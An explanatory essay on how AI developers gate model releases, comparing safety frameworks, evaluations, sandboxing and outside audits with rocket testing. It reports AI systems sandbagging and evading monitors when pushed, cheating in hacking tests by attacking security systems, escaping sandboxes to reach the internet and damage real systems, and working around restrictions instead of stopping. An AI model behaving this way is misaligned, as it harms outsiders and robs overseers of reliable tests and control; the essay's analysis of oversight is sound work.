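A company whose agent only pays refunds can test it on refunds, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, because people will use the model for things nobody predicted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore base their release gates mainly on the worst harm a model could do or help someone do. Each has published a safety framework that describes these gates.

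### Dangerous abilities and reliable behaviour

When a gate concerns a dangerous ability, success in the test counts against release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. In a test built on 20 known flaws in a browser engine, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

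A few such successes are enough to show that a model has a capability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model may also hide what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

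A gate on behaviour measures how often a model does something it shouldn't, so, like a flight-test criterion, it needs a specified number of runs. OpenAI tried to trick Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the filters that OpenAI places around the model.

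In another test, OpenAI set hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible, and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so Astra's result is hard to interpret. No cheating in 30 runs, for example, would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a cheating rate of almost 10%.

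### The gates at three companies

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe, and one covers AI that automates research, including AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

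| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | A move to the next stage of development or release | Checks for dangerous abilities throughout a model's life |
| What the company must show | How large the remaining risk is, and why the benefits justify it | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case, before broad release |
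| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

All three companies let their own people decide. Anthropic also requires its board and an independent trust to approve a risk report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky. A critique titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new version better than the last but calls its governance section thin, because the framework still relies on internal judgement. In rocketry, the agency that owns the payload can refuse to fly it, but none of an AI model's millions of users can refuse the model on behalf of the rest.

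OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for what happens after a model crosses a threshold. A model with "High" ability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Anthropic had a comparable rule until February 2026. Its policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version makes recommendations for the whole industry and sets out more modest plans for Anthropic itself. It commits the company to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, for instance if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the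 pace of development. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic's reasoning may be right about the total risk, but it weakens the gate, because a criterion that lapses when a competitor goes ahead depends on what competitors do as well as on the model. Not all other companies have stopping rules either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 companies' policies.

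A company can also decide that it has crossed a threshold before any model demonstrates it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold, though with some uncertainty (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take months to build, but no test result can confirm or refute the decision at the time, so outsiders have to rely on the company's reasoning.

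### How much a model may change before a full assessment

Developers change their models often, and a full assessment can take weeks, so each framework needs a rule for when an old assessment still applies. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also has such a rule. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | What makes a fuller assessment due | How the company establishes similarity |
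|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of further training | It assumes similarity below those limits |
| Anthropic now | A "significantly more capable" model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | It uses its own judgement |
| OpenAI, for its reports under EU rules | New abilities from further training, or new integrations that raise the risk | It has to notice the change |
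| EU Code of Practice | Any of three conditions for similarity fails | It tests abilities and mostly assumes behaviour |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the methods raises effective compute fourfold. The fourfold figure was a convention, and the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold rise. Anthropic doubled its original three-month time limit after finding that frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests and missing one deadline by three days.

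The old rule called for tests each time effective compute quadrupled, so it had the advantage of requiring them more often when progress sped up. Anthropic's present schedule of a report every three to six months does not adjust in this way. In an example from the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, which means it quadruples in about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, effective compute would quadruple in about 3.8 months, and the old rule would require tests twice as often.

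Anthropic publishes an extra analysis whenever it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly". Anthropic tests new models and publishes the results with each release, which gives it evidence for the judgement, but an outsider can't tell in advance what result would require an extra analysis. The company may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

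OpenAI's rule focuses more on configuration. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if connecting the model to new software raises the risk, even if the model itself is unchanged. OpenAI also checks at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

The EU provision comes closest to an explicit test of similarity. It lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has completed the full assessment, if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference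 in design, behaviour or safeguards that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip some of the usual work, including independent external evaluation.

The benchmark condition works well for abilities. If the old model couldn't help someone build a weapon, a less capable one probably can't either. The condition is a poor guide to behaviour, because a less capable model can behave worse. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests. The condition on known differences covers behaviour, but a developer won't know of a difference it hasn't looked for.

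When NASA and the FAA give rockets and aircraft credit for heritage, they also have to decide whether old evidence still applies. The first Ariane 5 was lost after nobody tested whether software proven on Ariane 4 would work on the new rocket's trajectory. AI developers can run this kind of test for far less money by giving the old and new models the same inputs. A reasonable rule would allow a shorter assessment only if the new model does no worse than the old one on both the ability benchmarks and a large set of behaviour tests.

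### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sealed computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

Astra spent an unusually long time in the first stage. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Astra had played no part in the incident, but on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards the company then required, including stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring whenever Astra used software tools. If the monitors flag a serious violation, staff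 are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. The company kept its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August.

Before employees could use models like Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This evaluation could block internal use. For the public release, the company relied on the refusal and cheating results, further attempts to break the safeguards, and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the simulation, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour roughly half as often with Astra as with Sol.

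OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It restricted the most advanced hacking abilities further, to a small group of testers at first, with customers in a programme for cyber defenders to follow. Limiting early access in this way resembles flying a cheap payload on an early launch.

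The evidence shows that Astra was better than Sol in most respects. It is less clear that Astra was good enough, because OpenAI's two release posts compare it with Sol but give no pass marks. Half as many flags as Sol is acceptable only if Sol's rate was at most twice the acceptable rate. The posts also don't state what result would justify extending the advanced abilities from the testers to the defenders.

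Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI went ahead partly because Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and because it broke fewer security rules in its other tests. But the monitors are meant to catch faults that those tests missed, and they would be less likely to catch such a fault in Astra than in Sol.

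OpenAI does sometimes hold back a model at a release gate. In November it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example, saying the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### When a test harms outsiders

Before a rocket test, the launch range clears people from the area. For the same purpose, AI developers use sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep models away from real systems. Several sandboxes failed in 2026. Agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

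Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models lacked the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

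The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. The overall rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts is almost meaningless because the transcripts were not independent tests of the same danger. Nearly all came from environments without the faulty connection. In an environment that had it, a model told to attack simulated targets might often have attacked real ones.

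On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude acting on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so a bad connection does not explain everything. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

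That restriction protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less like real use. Released models browse the web, fill in forms and deal with pages that change without warning. If testers can use only copies of websites, a model first encounters the real web when employees or customers use it. The engineering rule "test like you fly" is meant to prevent this. OpenAI similarly trains its frontier models without live internet access. Both companies therefore need a small, closely watched stage between the sandbox and general release, with a quick way to stop the model.

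Anthropic has built part of this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers should still score a blocked attempt as a failure of the model. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of counting a rocket flight as a clean test just because the payload reached orbit.

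### Whether an outsider can stop a release

The US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began by making voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to examine major new models before and after their release. It could tell a developer about a problem but could not block the model. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, though it would not require the model to pass the tests.

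According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically review AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to stop distribution of the model. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

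Under this draft, the evaluator cannot block or delay a release itself. It can only start a process that might lead a judge to do so, possibly after the model is in use. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer from a ban but not the harm to the public from leaving the model available. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that such a drastic power needs a check against abuse. He conceded that it was probably time to revisit the 50-death threshold, and that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

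Because evidence about rare failures is nearly always missing, the burden of proof matters more here than the number of deaths. At a rocket gate, the programme must show that the vehicle is ready, and it has to wait if it lacks the evidence. The draft bill would instead require the government to show that a model is dangerous, so the model would be released if that evidence were missing.

Developers have also invited auditors to work inside their companies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

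In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of that promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replies in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

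Anthropic commissions a check of whether it follows its own procedures about once a year. It also requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the full review finished before its board considers the report. Until then, the reviewers can't delay the current decision, though they can embarrass the company or influence its next one.

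### Safety cases and false assurance

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them when deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. OpenAI now wants one before each large training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

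Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and the first argument for it is Anthropic's experience with its earlier models. This is a heritage claim, so its strength depends on how similar the new models are to the old ones.

Critics worry that writing a safety case can convince people of something they haven't checked. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after contractors had completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the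 people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If a case depends on eight independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66%. Some of Anthropic's claims support each other, so its argument can still hold if one of them is wrong. A reader has to work out which claims have this support and which ones the whole case depends on.

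Supporters reply that the assumptions exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and that reviewers can challenge only the ones that are written down. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. A reviewer can ask answerable questions about each, such as what result would have shown the claim to be false and whether anyone ran that test. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

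Anthropic's August report drew this kind of criticism in November, when METR concluded that it had understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's method but still agreed that the risk was low. METR could make a specific objection because Anthropic had put its reasoning in writing. But by the time the criticism came, about three months after the report, Anthropic had already launched new models.
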